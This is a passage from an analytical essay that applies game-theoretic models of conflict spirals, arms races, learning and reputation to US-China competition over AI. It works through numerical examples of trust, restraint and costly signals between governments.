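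These results depend on governments caring only about the current round. At a trust of 0.31, trying restraint lowers a government's payoff that round by about 0.41 on average, but it has a 29% chance of restoring mutual restraint, which is worth about 1 in every later round. A government that gave full weight to even the next two rounds would find the attempt worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky rule out such attempts to keep the model simple, and they suggest that a more forward-looking leader might break a trap. Permanent traps are therefore less plausible between governments that plan ahead, though each might still wait for the other to take the risk.

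### Private and public misreadings

In the example, Washington does not know what Beijing saw in round 1. This is a misunderstanding in the sense defined earlier, and the trap depends on it. If Washington had known about Beijing's error, it would have expected even a security-seeking Beijing to accelerate in round 2, and would have learned nothing about Beijing's aims from that move.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse this case by making each report public, so that both governments know how the second government read the first one's move. Beijing still loses trust in Washington after the error in round 1, and still accelerates in round 2. But Washington's own trust stays at 0.90, so it shows restraint again in round 3. Beijing has a 95% chance of reading this correctly, which would prove that Washington is security-seeking. If Beijing makes another error, Washington tries again in round 5. The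 probability that Beijing misreads both attempts is 0.25%, and two security-seeking governments are certain to settle on mutual restraint eventually.

If Washington knows how Beijing read its move, it can interpret Beijing's reaction correctly and keep showing restraint until Beijing recognizes it. Washington does not have to persuade Beijing that its reading was mistaken.

In practice, governments rarely know how their rivals have interpreted a move. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example of a border skirmish, one country may blame a hot-headed lieutenant or see a change of strategy, and the other will have trouble finding out which. Governments also keep their intelligence assessments of AI programmes secret. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could make some misreadings public, but only if each side is willing to explain how it interpreted a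 move, which might reveal what its intelligence services can and cannot see.

Private misreadings also help explain why the two sides in a conflict often disagree about who started it. In the trap, Beijing believes Washington accelerated first, in round 1. Washington remembers showing restraint in round 1 and seeing Beijing accelerate in round 2. Each account fits everything its government observed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, on the same pattern in Northern Ireland, where everyone claimed to be reacting to someone else's violence.

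They also cite evidence from Croatia, where people in some villages could pick up Serbian radio stations in the late 2000s that broadcast nationalist content to a Serbian audience. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that people in these villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and put up more anti-Serbian graffiti. Playing the broadcasts to Croatian students also increased their hostility to Serbs. This supports one step of the argument, that messages meant for a domestic audience can make foreigners more hostile. It does not show that the Croatian listeners were wrong about what they heard, or that a spiral followed. A spiral would also require Serbs to react to the Croatian response without knowing what had caused it.

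### Why some spirals end

Most long conflicts end, which a model of permanent traps cannot explain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky addressed this in their 2014 model, where decision-makers know they are in a conflict but not how it began. Each side is a series of generations, and each generation sees only the other side's most recent move. Everyone knows how many rounds have passed.

Suppose again that π is 0.05, and that a single misread move is enough to keep both sides accelerating. A leader who sees the rival accelerate has to ask how likely that would be if the rival were security-seeking. After t opportunities for error, the probability that at least one error has occurred is 1 − (1 − π)^t. That is the likelihood ratio, and it rises with time:

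- after one opportunity it is 0.05, and trust falls from 0.90 to 0.31;
- after two it is 0.10, and trust falls to 0.47;
- after three it is 0.14, and trust falls only to 0.56.

Showing restraint requires trust of at least 0.53. The first two generations accelerate if they see acceleration, and the third tries restraint whatever it sees. If the other side is security-seeking and reads that restraint correctly, both hold back until the next error. If the other side misreads it, a new spiral begins, because any security-seeking rival would have shown restraint in that round. The result is a *cycle* in which spirals alternate with periods of peace.

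Leaders in this model try restraint because a conflict that could have begun by accident at many points is weak evidence about the rival's aims. They do so without becoming more peaceful or discovering who started the conflict. Leaders in the earlier trap cannot reason this way because they remember the whole history, so each knows that its rival had only one or two chances to make a mistake before the acceleration began.

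Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply the model to Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars from 1851 onwards. After four mostly peaceful decades, fighting resumed in the 1940s. When the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, mobs took to the streets of Bogotá, and Conservatives saw the unrest as a Liberal move against them. A power-sharing agreement in 1957 ended the violence, and some of the most hard-line leaders negotiated it. The model can explain why hard-liners would make peace even if their aims had not changed. But they may have just been exhausted, and the political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn, whom the paper cites, points to the parties' shared horror at the violence as well as to what they had learned. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that only serious empirical work could show whether their mechanism explains real conflicts.

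The fixed timetable is artificial, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky also solve a version in which leaders do not know how many rounds have passed. In that version, a leader who sees acceleration tries restraint with a constant probability. With the same payoffs and prior, that probability is about 37% per round if π is 0.05 and 8% if π is 0.01. Spirals are still temporary if leaders remember any fixed number of past moves, or a fixed number of old grievances, but the cycles are no longer regular.

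In the basic model, spirals last longer when initial trust is lower or when a side loses more by holding back alone. They are shorter when mutual acceleration is worse for both sides. If Washington and Beijing both came to believe that a race would probably end in an AI catastrophe, they should be willing to try restraint sooner, even if the catastrophe would be equally bad for a government that had held back and one that had raced.

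### How common accidental spirals are

Kydd claims that few conflicts are between two security-seeking states, especially when information is good. This claim comes from a model in which states make only a limited number of choices, so a mistake has little time to grow. If their intelligence is nearly always right, they also rarely misjudge each other.

In the model of cycles, better information makes spirals rarer but also longer. When errors are rare, apparent acceleration is strong evidence that the rival is expansionist, so leaders need more time before they can attribute it to an accident. With the payoffs and prior used so far, leaders try restraint every 3 rounds if π is 5%, every 12 rounds if it is 1%, and every 118 rounds if it is 0.1%. Even as π approaches zero, the share of rounds that two security-seeking governments spend in conflict does not. Under the formula in the 2014 paper,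 it approaches about 6% if the prior probability of an expansionist rival is 0.10, and about 23% if that probability is 0.30.

Kydd's claim is about the share of all conflicts, so these figures need comparing with the conflicts that expansionist governments cause. If each government is expansionist with probability 0.10, both are security-seeking with probability 0.81, and such pairs are in conflict 6% of the time. At least one is expansionist with probability 0.19, and those pairs are in conflict nearly all the time. Accidental conflict therefore makes up about 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.19), or one fifth, of the total. The share is also close to one fifth when the prior is 0.30, because lower trust increases both kinds of conflict.

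So even in a model that Acemoglu and Wolitzky present as a challenge to Kydd, most conflict still involves an expansionist government. But Kydd's expectation that better information will make the accidental share negligible does not hold in the model. That share is a fifth, which is large enough to matter to a government deciding whether its rival is hostile or only frightened.

The result also depends on limited memory. If governments remember everything they have seen, misreadings are private, and errors are rare, a trap between two security-seeking governments begins only when one misreads the other's first move. The probability of a trap is then π, which goes to zero as information improves. At an error rate of 1%, only about 4% of the pairs locked in permanent conflict would consist of two security-seeking governments, much as Kydd expects. The United States and China keep records going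 back decades, which brings them closer to full memory. But officials change, and a file on what a rival did ten years ago may not record what the rival thought it was responding to.

These long-run shares may also matter little for AI. If π is 1%, leaders in the model of cycles first try to end a spiral after 12 rounds. A ten-round competition would end before then. The probability of at least one error in those ten rounds is about 10%. In a short competition, reading the first few moves correctly matters much more than how long spirals last.

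Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that better monitoring by international organisations, including inspection, may reduce conflict only slightly on its own, because it prevents some spirals but lengthens the rest. An organisation that also raises governments' initial trust can reduce conflict much more. In their model, conflict between security-seeking governments disappears when both the error rate and the initial suspicion approach zero.

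### The fear of starting a race

Governments that care about the future have another reason to hold back, because accelerating might provoke a race. Balsgaard adds this fear to Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's well-known model of an arms race.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) sets out the original game, in which two players decide once, at the same time, whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how inclined it is to arm, but not how inclined the other is. Nearly all players would like both sides to abstain, but there is a small chance that a player will arm whatever the other does. That chance makes the most nervous of the peaceful players arm, which gives slightly less nervous players a reason to arm too, and so on.

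Balsgaard uses a version in which the cost of building a nuclear weapon is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across states. Suppose that being the only one with the weapon is worth 0.2 and being the only one without it means a loss of 0.6. States with costs below 0.2 are *hawks*, which would build even if the rival never did. States with costs above 0.6 are *doves*, which would never build. The rest build only if they think the rival is likely enough to do so. If the 20% who are hawks build, fear of them raises the share of states that want to build to 28%. Fear of that larger group raises the share to 31%, and it levels off at 33%.

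When the game is repeated, a state that builds can expect any rival except a dove to build from the next round on. If states give the next round 90% of the weight of the current one, the share that build at the start falls from 33% to 11%. Many hawks and all the states in the middle now hold back. The probability that neither of two states ever builds rises from 44% to 80%.

Doves have opposite effects in the two games. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and varies the share of doves.

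| Share of doves | States that build in the one-shot game | States that build at the start of the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 4% |
| 40% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 22% | 18% |

In the one-shot game, doves reassure their rivals. In the repeated game, they also make it more likely that a hawk can build without provoking a response, and this second effect is stronger. Balsgaard concludes that a state should make its promise to go without nuclear weapons conditional on others doing the same. His formula only partly supports this, because one number sets both the share of doves and the harm from being left behind. Moving down the table therefore also reduces the harm of being the only state without the weapon, and the model cannot separate the two changes.

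Balsgaard offers the model as an explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. Fear of provoking a rival could explain this, but so could the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics. The number of nuclear powers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, observe that standard theory predicts more cooperation when states meet repeatedly, but the wider historical record shows cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, with very little lasting peace without arms.

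The fear of starting a race may be weaker for AI than in Balsgaard's examples. His result requires states to give the next round more than half the weight of the current one. If each round had a 50% chance of producing AGI and so ending the competition, even a perfectly patient government would give the next round only half the weight, which is too little to meet that condition.

His states also see each other's moves correctly and punish permanently. If two governments followed the same strategy but each misread the other's restraint 5% of the time, they would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm. The threat meant to discourage a hawk from accelerating would usually start a race that neither government had chosen.

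## Whether beliefs settle on the truth, and what happens when governments change

Two security-seeking governments in a trap each expect the other to accelerate, and every round confirms the expectation. Each learns to predict the other's actions but wrongly believes that the other is probably expansionist. The best-known theorem about learning in repeated games covers only predictions of actions.

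In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and has beliefs about the others' *strategies*, which are plans for what to do after every possible history of play. Each follows the strategy that is best given its beliefs, taking future payoffs into account, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule.

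The players can have different priors, and those priors can be badly wrong, but their beliefs must be compatible with the plans the others actually follow. The simplest way to meet this condition is for the prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that Beijing gives some positive probability, however small, to Washington's actual plan. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) explains that a weaker condition is enough, which is that Beijing gives positive probability to everything that has a positive probability of happening.

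Suppose Beijing gives Washington's true plan a one-in-a-million chance and is almost sure of a different plan. If each move Beijing sees is twice as likely under the true plan as under the other one, each round doubles the odds in favour of the true plan. The odds are about even after twenty rounds and about a thousand to one in favour after thirty.

Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players' predictions of future play become accurate in the long run, and that play comes to resemble a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, which is a problem if the competition lasts only ten rounds. It also assumes that everyone sees every move correctly.

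Even with unlimited time and perfect intelligence, a state might be unable to tell which plan its rival is following. Bayes' rule eliminates a mistaken hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicts something different from what happens. If two possible plans prescribe the same moves in every situation that arises, and differ only in situations that never arise, their relative odds never change. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends the theorem to AI agents that act on a guess sampled from their beliefs about an opponent, but that guarantee also covers only the path that play takes.

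### What ordinary rivalry cannot teach

The situation that matters most in AI competition may be one that has never arisen, in which one state has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on the others lastingly. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington might be following one of two plans. Under both, Washington shows restraint while the two countries are nearly level. If Washington gained a decisive advantage, it would keep cooperating under the first plan and dictate terms under the second.

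Every American move made while the two countries are nearly equal is then equally likely under either plan, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If Beijing initially assigns the cooperative plan a probability of 0.6, that probability should still be 0.6 after fifty rounds of perfect American behaviour.

Ordinary rounds can teach Beijing how Washington would act with a decisive advantage only if Beijing already believes this is connected to how Washington acts between equals. Beijing might think that 70% of the governments that hold back as equals would also hold back with a decisive advantage. Fifty rounds in which Washington held back could then make Beijing certain of its restraint between equals, but only 70% confident of its restraint after a breakthrough. That is well below the trust of about 98% that restraint required in the earlier example, where a rival's lasting hold counted as a loss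 of 20.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium* in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

Suppose Beijing can either keep pace with Washington, for a payoff of 0, or let Washington pull decisively ahead. Washington would then either share the benefits, which is worth 1 to Beijing, or impose its will, which is worth −20. Washington would in fact share them, but Beijing puts the probability of that at only 0.9. Letting Washington lead therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so Beijing keeps pace. As a result, it never learns what Washington would have done, and its estimate never improves. Beijing would let Washington lead only if it put the probability that Washington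 would impose its will below 1/21, or about 5%.

This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because Beijing's best reply to Washington's real strategy is to let Washington lead. But the same moves would occur in a Nash equilibrium where Washington *would* impose its will, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell the two apart. Kalai and Lehrer's players may therefore come to behave as if they were in equilibrium and still be badly wrong about each other. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Eddie Dekel and others that players who learn without a common prior, as Washington and Beijing probably do, can reach a self-confirming equilibrium that is not Nash.

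People often correct this kind of mistake by experimenting. A shop that wrongly fears a price war can cut one price for a week and see what its competitors do. Beijing could only experiment by letting Washington gain a lasting hold over it, and it could not undo a bad result. The opposite mistake is just as hard to detect, because a government might trust its rival after decades of good conduct between equals and discover its error only once the rival had a decisive lead. How a state uses small, temporary leads or treats much weaker countries is probably better evidence than how it treats an equal, but it is still indirect.

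### When even the next move is hard to predict

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that requiring a grain of truth can conflict with the assumption that players choose their best strategy. His example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ.

Suppose each player gives some probability to the other always showing heads, always showing tails, or choosing at random every round. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply if the other player really used one of these strategies. But none of the three is a best reply to such beliefs, because a player who expects to learn something should plan to use it. The first player would naturally see what the second shows in round one and show that side from then on. The second would see what the first shows and then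 keep showing the opposite side. Each has then chosen a strategy to which the other gave no probability.

If both happen to start with heads, the first player shows heads in every later round and the second shows tails. The first player has seen one head, which rules out "always tails", and then a tail, which rules out "always heads", so only "random" is left on its list. It loses every round from the second onwards while believing that its opponent is tossing a coin.

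Adding more complicated strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply becomes more complicated too. Nachbar proves that the conflict arises in many repeated games when beliefs are diverse enough and do not favour particular strategies in advance. He claims only that caution and rationality do not guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction is likely to fail.

The obstacle is smaller in games where the players want to coordinate. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, rather than every strategy in some large set. Learning an equilibrium is then possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. The stag hunt is one of these, so two security-seeking governments have more reason for hope than Nachbar's result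 alone suggests.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, find a stronger limit by making the payoffs private as well. In their version of matching pennies, neither player knows how much the other values the prizes. Whatever a player predicts about the other's next move, one of its own actions will almost always look at least slightly better, and a rational player takes that action with certainty. An opponent who predicts well will foresee that action and also respond with certainty. But no pair of certain actions is best for both players, so at least one of them must have predicted badly.

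Both players could predict well only if at least one of them randomised, and a rational player randomises only when two actions are worth exactly the same to it. A player can have formed only finitely many different predictions by any given round, while its payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young prove that some games have this problem whatever the players' priors, learning rules or patience, and that substantial errors recur for ever.

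Average behaviour can be regular even when individual choices remain hard to predict. If China hid training runs in one of two regions and American analysts had to choose where to search, they would be playing a version of matching pennies. The analysts might learn that China used each region about half the time and never become good at finding the next run. A rival's choice between restraint and acceleration is easier to learn in a stag hunt, because a correct prediction helps both sides.

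### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

In an earlier example, Britain and Japan drew opposite conclusions about China from a single model release. A long record should make agreement more likely. If two observers know how often each type of government would make each kind of move, they can start with very different priors and still end up agreeing, because the accumulated evidence outweighs the priors.

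Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, drop the assumption that observers know how often each type of government makes aggressive moves. Suppose that over many years 60% of China's moves look aggressive. Neither Britain nor Japan is sure what share to expect from a frightened security-seeking government or from a careful expansionist one. British analysts think a security-seeking government is twice as likely as an expansionist one to produce a 60% share. Japanese analysts think the reverse. If both start with a 0.60 probability that China is security-seeking, Britain ends at 0.75 and Japan at 0.43.

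The two governments agree about the share but disagree about what it indicates, so their estimates will never converge, even if another thousand moves let them measure the share more precisely. Neither becomes certain, because each thinks either type could have produced the same record. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that even a very small doubt about how to interpret the signals can cause substantial disagreement, depending on how much probability observers assign to large errors of interpretation.

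Internal records explaining why Beijing made particular moves could bring Britain's and Japan's beliefs closer together. The records would help both countries judge how often a frightened government does things that look aggressive.

### When trust drifts

In the discussion so far, each government has kept one type for the whole competition. Real governments can change their aims between observations, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A rival that was security-seeking when it last gave clear evidence of its aims may no longer be.

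Let t be a government's trust in its rival. Let e be the chance that a security-seeking rival turns expansionist before the next round, and d the chance that an expansionist one turns back. Without any news:

next trust = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)d

The first term is the probability that the rival was security-seeking and still is. The second is the probability that it was expansionist and has changed. Suppose e is 0.10, d is 0.05 and trust starts at 0.95. After one round without news, trust is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.86. Over the next three rounds it falls to 0.78, 0.71 and then 0.66, which is below the two thirds needed for restraint, although the rival has done nothing suspicious.

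"Without news" can include periods when the rival is active. Trust drifts in almost the same way whether the rival does nothing or makes only moves that either type would make, such as announcing new data centres.

With these numbers, trust drifts towards d / (d + e), which is one third, whatever its starting point. Even a government that once trusted its rival completely falls below the threshold in the fifth round without news. It could avoid this by getting clear evidence at least every four rounds. If d is at least twice e, the long-run level is two thirds or higher, and a lack of news alone never brings a trusting government below the threshold. The result therefore depends on how often hostile governments turn peaceful compared with how often peaceful ones turn hostile, and nobody has good estimates of either rate for great powers.

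Old evidence also loses value. In this example, a past observation's effect on trust shrinks by 15% per round, so about a fifth of it remains after ten rounds.

The constant rates e and d suit gradual change, such as one faction slowly gaining influence. Elections concentrate the risk at a known date. If a round is a year, four rounds last as long as an American presidential term. Beijing could assume that Washington's aims change only at elections, with e = 0.32 and d = 0.16 replacing the annual rates. Its trust would remain at 0.95 until the election and then drop at once to 0.65, almost the same level as under gradual drift. Beijing could revise this figure before the new president's first AI decisions, because campaign statements and appointments are also evidence.

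The timing of a succession in China is harder to predict. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and China removed the term limit on its presidency in 2018. American analysts may therefore assume a small chance of change in any given year and a large chance in the year he leaves office. If he left unexpectedly, Washington's trust in China could fall sharply before the new leadership had acted.

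Policy reversals are even harder to interpret, because a government can reverse a policy without changing its aims. For example, the president who approved the H200 chip sales had promised five months earlier to win the AI race. A Chinese analyst who sees no change of aims behind the sales should leave e and d unchanged and consider only how likely each type was to approve them. An analyst who treats every reversal as a change of type will discard earlier evidence too quickly.

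Drift can also help end conflicts. In the trap described earlier, trust stays at about 0.31 if types are fixed. Suppose instead that in each round a hostile government turns peaceful with probability d = 0.10, and a peaceful one turns hostile with probability e = 0.02. Trust then rises to 0.56 after five rounds, above the 0.53 needed to try restraint again. A government can reach this point without any sign that its rival has changed, because a change becomes more likely as time passes.

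### Why a reputation for restraint can fade

A government may also pretend to be more peaceful than it is. An *opportunistic* government would rather accelerate while its rival holds back, but unlike an expansionist one, it will sometimes show restraint to win the rival's trust. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) ask in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* whether a reputation gained this way can last.

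In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. The opponents think the long-lived player is either *committed*, and takes the same action in every round, or *normal*, and chooses whatever action serves it best. They see only an unreliable signal of what it did. The player's reputation is the probability the opponents assign to it being committed.

Over many rounds, Washington learns what kind of government it faces, because an opportunistic Beijing cannot keep up a perfect imitation of a government committed to restraint. If it did, both kinds of government would produce the same signals, and an occasional alarming report would not change Washington's beliefs. Beijing could then accelerate secretly without damaging its reputation, so it would have no reason to keep imitating. It must therefore accelerate at least some of the time, which makes the signals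 informative.

The result depends on imperfect observation. If Washington saw every move correctly, a single act of acceleration would expose Beijing, and fear of exposure could keep an opportunistic government restrained forever. When observation is imperfect, one small deviation does almost no harm to a player's reputation, but Cripps and colleagues show that many such deviations eventually reveal the player's type. The result also extends, under further conditions, to two long-lived players, which is closer to the situation of two governments.

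A security-seeking government does not have this problem, because the theorem applies only to a reputation for behaviour that would not be part of an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium in a stag hunt, so such a government has no incentive to cheat on a rival that is holding back.

The theorem does not show how quickly a false reputation fades, as Li and Pei (2021) point out in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*. Suppose an opportunistic Beijing secretly accelerates in 10% of rounds. American intelligence raises an alarm 85% of the time when Beijing accelerates and 5% of the time when it does not. An opportunistic Beijing then causes an alarm in 13% of rounds, and a committed one in 5%. One alarm lowers Washington's belief that Beijing is committed from 0.90 to 0.78, and each quiet round raises it slightly. If Beijing is opportunistic,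 the belief takes about 32 rounds on average to fall from 0.90 to two thirds, so Beijing could easily keep up the pretence through a ten-round competition.

If types are permanent, a government also cannot repair a damaged reputation. Once Washington has proved that Beijing is opportunistic, nothing Beijing does later can change Washington's belief. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of long-run reputation needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about a player's type, such as types that change over time.

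Christopher Phelan's *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006) models a government that switches from time to time between trustworthy and untrustworthy types, without citizens seeing when. The government gains by committing to low taxes, because citizens then invest, but once they have, it is tempted to seize their wealth. Phelan finds that untrustworthy governments betray the public at unpredictable times, and that trust then returns only gradually.

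The drift formula shows roughly why. Suppose again that e is 0.10 and d is 0.05, with e now the chance that a committed government turns opportunistic and d the chance of the reverse. An open betrayal reduces trust to zero. By the next round, trust has drifted up to 0.05 because a committed government may have taken over. If opportunistic governments show restraint half the time, each clear observation of restraint doubles the odds that the government is committed. After six restrained rounds in a row, trust is back to 0.71 at the start of the seventh.

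Changing types also limit how high trust can go. With e at 0.10, trust at the start of a round can never exceed 0.90, however good the rival's record is. Because some doubt remains even about a well-trusted government, an opportunistic government always has some reason to behave well, and its rival to keep watching.

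## How a government can make its restraint believable

An opportunistic government behaves well partly because its rival is watching. The rival knows this, so it should give good behaviour less weight. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one correct report of restraint proves that a government is security-seeking, but only because governments in the model don't care about later rounds. An expansionist government that plans ahead may hold back while it is weak and accelerate once it has caught up.

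Restraint is much better evidence of a government's intentions when that government could have gained by accelerating. Suppose Washington puts the probability that Beijing is security-seeking rather than expansionist at 0.60, and a security-seeking Beijing would show restraint with probability 0.95. If Beijing is far behind, an expansionist government there might also hold back with probability 0.90, to avoid provoking a stronger rival. Seeing restraint then raises Washington's estimate only to 0.61. If Beijing is level or ahead, and an expansionist government would hold back with probability 0.10, the same restraint raises the estimate to 0.93.

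Baliga and Sjöström give the example of a 1935 naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. British leaders found it hard to assess Hitler's real strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that Germany had hidden its goals from its enemies, and that they had let it slip through the "risky zone" until it was better armed than they were.

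### How imitation works

Even a tiny doubt about a player's type can make it worthwhile for that player to imitate another type. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) study a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of a series of markets. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last market, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares. The backward reasoning described earlier then implies that its threat to fight also fails in every earlier market.

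Suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. An ordinary store will then fight early on to look like one that does. If a competitor would gain as much from peaceful entry as it would lose in a fight, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten markets remain.

The same reasoning applies to restraint. Suppose Washington and Beijing have ten rounds left. In each round, Beijing first chooses restraint or acceleration, considering only that round, and Washington responds after seeing the choice. A committed Washington always matches Beijing's choice. An opportunistic Washington gets a payoff of 1 from mutual restraint but 1.5 from accelerating against a restrained Beijing. Beijing gets 1 if Washington returns its restraint, −1 if Washington doesn't, and 0 if both accelerate. Beijing will hold back if it thinks Washington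 is at least 50% likely to reciprocate.

Suppose Beijing initially sees only a 0.10 probability that Washington is committed. An opportunistic Washington would gain an extra 0.5 now by cheating, but would end Beijing's restraint for good. In equilibrium, an opportunistic Washington reciprocates with certainty for the first six rounds and may cheat from the seventh. Beijing holds back throughout those six rounds but remains 90% sure that Washington is opportunistic, because both types would have behaved the same way.

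The earlier argument that a known last round destroys cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma assumed that each side was certain of the other's payoffs. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that rational players may cooperate early in such a game if they are unsure of each other's types. Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

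An opportunistic government gains by imitating a committed one only if it gives enough weight to the future. In the ten-round example, an opportunistic Washington must give the next round at least a third of the weight it gives the current one. If it thought each round had more than a two-thirds chance of being the last, it would cheat at the first opportunity, so one round of returned restraint would prove that Washington was committed.

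A government committed to restraint can also build a reputation for it, even with a very suspicious rival. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. If the opponents give any positive probability to the player always taking the action it would most like to commit to, a patient enough player can secure almost the full benefit of that commitment.

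Under the payoffs in the table, when the two governments move at the same time, Beijing accelerates if it puts the probability of American restraint below two thirds. Each time it accelerates and Washington still holds back, Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is committed to restraint grows by a factor of at least 1.5. Starting from 0.10, this can happen at most five times. Compared with racing throughout, Washington might lose 1 in each of those five rounds, but it would gain 1 in every round after that. At worst, it would break even over ten rounds and come out 10 ahead over twenty.

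In Fudenberg and Levine's model, each opponent plays only once, whereas Beijing could accelerate now to influence Washington later. Fudenberg and Levine also have to modify their result when the players do not move at the same time, because different strategies can then look the same. If Beijing always moves first and always accelerates, Washington never gets a chance to show that it would have answered restraint with restraint.

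A government can make its restraint believable even to a rival with a short memory. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, finds that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, a patient player can benefit from a good reputation when opponents see only a tally of its most recent actions. A longer memory can make punishment less likely. If Beijing sees one lapse in the past twenty rounds, it may reasonably put the chance of another in the next round at only about 5% and continue to hold back. Washington could then lapse once every twenty rounds without being punished.

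These models can just as easily explain belligerence. If Beijing suspects that Washington might enjoy confrontation, even an American government that doesn't enjoy it has a reason to act tough. Kreps and Wilson find that when both sides have such a reputation to protect, the contest resembles a game of chicken, with each side fighting on in the hope that the other will give in first. They suspect that an analyst could produce almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt for the players to have about each other, and they say game theory doesn't help the analyst choose it. Whether a government imitates restraint or aggression may therefore depend on what its rival already suspects about it.

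### Costs that tell the types apart

Restraint shows whether a government is expansionist or security-seeking only if an expansionist government would not copy it. A signal is *separating* if sending it means giving up more than an expansionist government would gain from its rival's trust, but no more than a security-seeking government would gain. If both types send the same signal, they are *pooling*, and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces.

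Suppose five rounds remain, and a trusting rival will hold back until it sees acceleration. A security-seeking government would gain 1 per round from mutual restraint, or 5 in total. An expansionist government that accelerated immediately would gain 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Only the security-seeking government would benefit from earning that trust with a signal that reduces the sender's payoff by 3, so a rival that sees the signal can be certain that the sender is security-seeking.

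But a patient expansionist government could hold back for four rounds and accelerate in the fifth, for a total payoff of 5.5. No single sacrifice can now separate the two types, because the expansionist government values being trusted more than the security-seeking one does, and any sacrifice large enough to deter it would also deter the security-seeking government.

A government can make its restraint believable by sending a signal that would hurt an expansionist government more. For example, by opening its data centres to foreign inspectors, a security-seeking government might lose 0.5 in commercial secrets, while an expansionist one might lose 6 because the inspectors would find the programme on which its plans depend. The security-seeking government would accept inspection to gain 5, but the expansionist one would refuse it even to gain 5.5. A government that wants to be believed should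 therefore look for concessions that would obstruct whatever its rival fears, even if they would otherwise do it little harm.

### Promising not to exploit a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest use this kind of reasoning to ask how the United States could make an especially difficult promise believable, namely that it would not threaten its rivals' survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call this promise "restraint", although a government could make it and still develop AI quickly. The promise is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely.

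Their appendices adapt a signalling game by James Fearon, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. Here the state tries to show the opposite:

1. Chance makes the United States either security-seeking or expansionist. It then chooses a signal.
2. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage.
3. If there is no attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

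Suppose that a war lowers each side's payoff by 5. Exploiting the advantage is worth 10 to an expansionist United States and nothing to a security-seeking one, and it lowers the rival's payoff by 20. If the United States leaves the advantage unused, both sides get 0. These numbers are invented but satisfy the model's conditions. Patell and Guest use variables instead of specific numbers to compare four kinds of cost, a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek.

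| Kind of cost | When the United States pays | Effect on an expansionist United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Deters it if the penalty is at least 10 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | None on its later choice |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | None on its later choice |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Deters it if the deposit is at least 10 |

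*Sunk costs*, like the single price in the previous example, fail to show restraint because an expansionist United States would accept higher ones than a security-seeking United States would. To prevent an attack, the expansionist state would accept a cost of up to 15, because it would avoid a loss of 5 and go on to gain 10. The security-seeking state would accept no more than 5, the loss it would avoid. *Installment costs*, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, have the same defect because the government bears them however it behaves.

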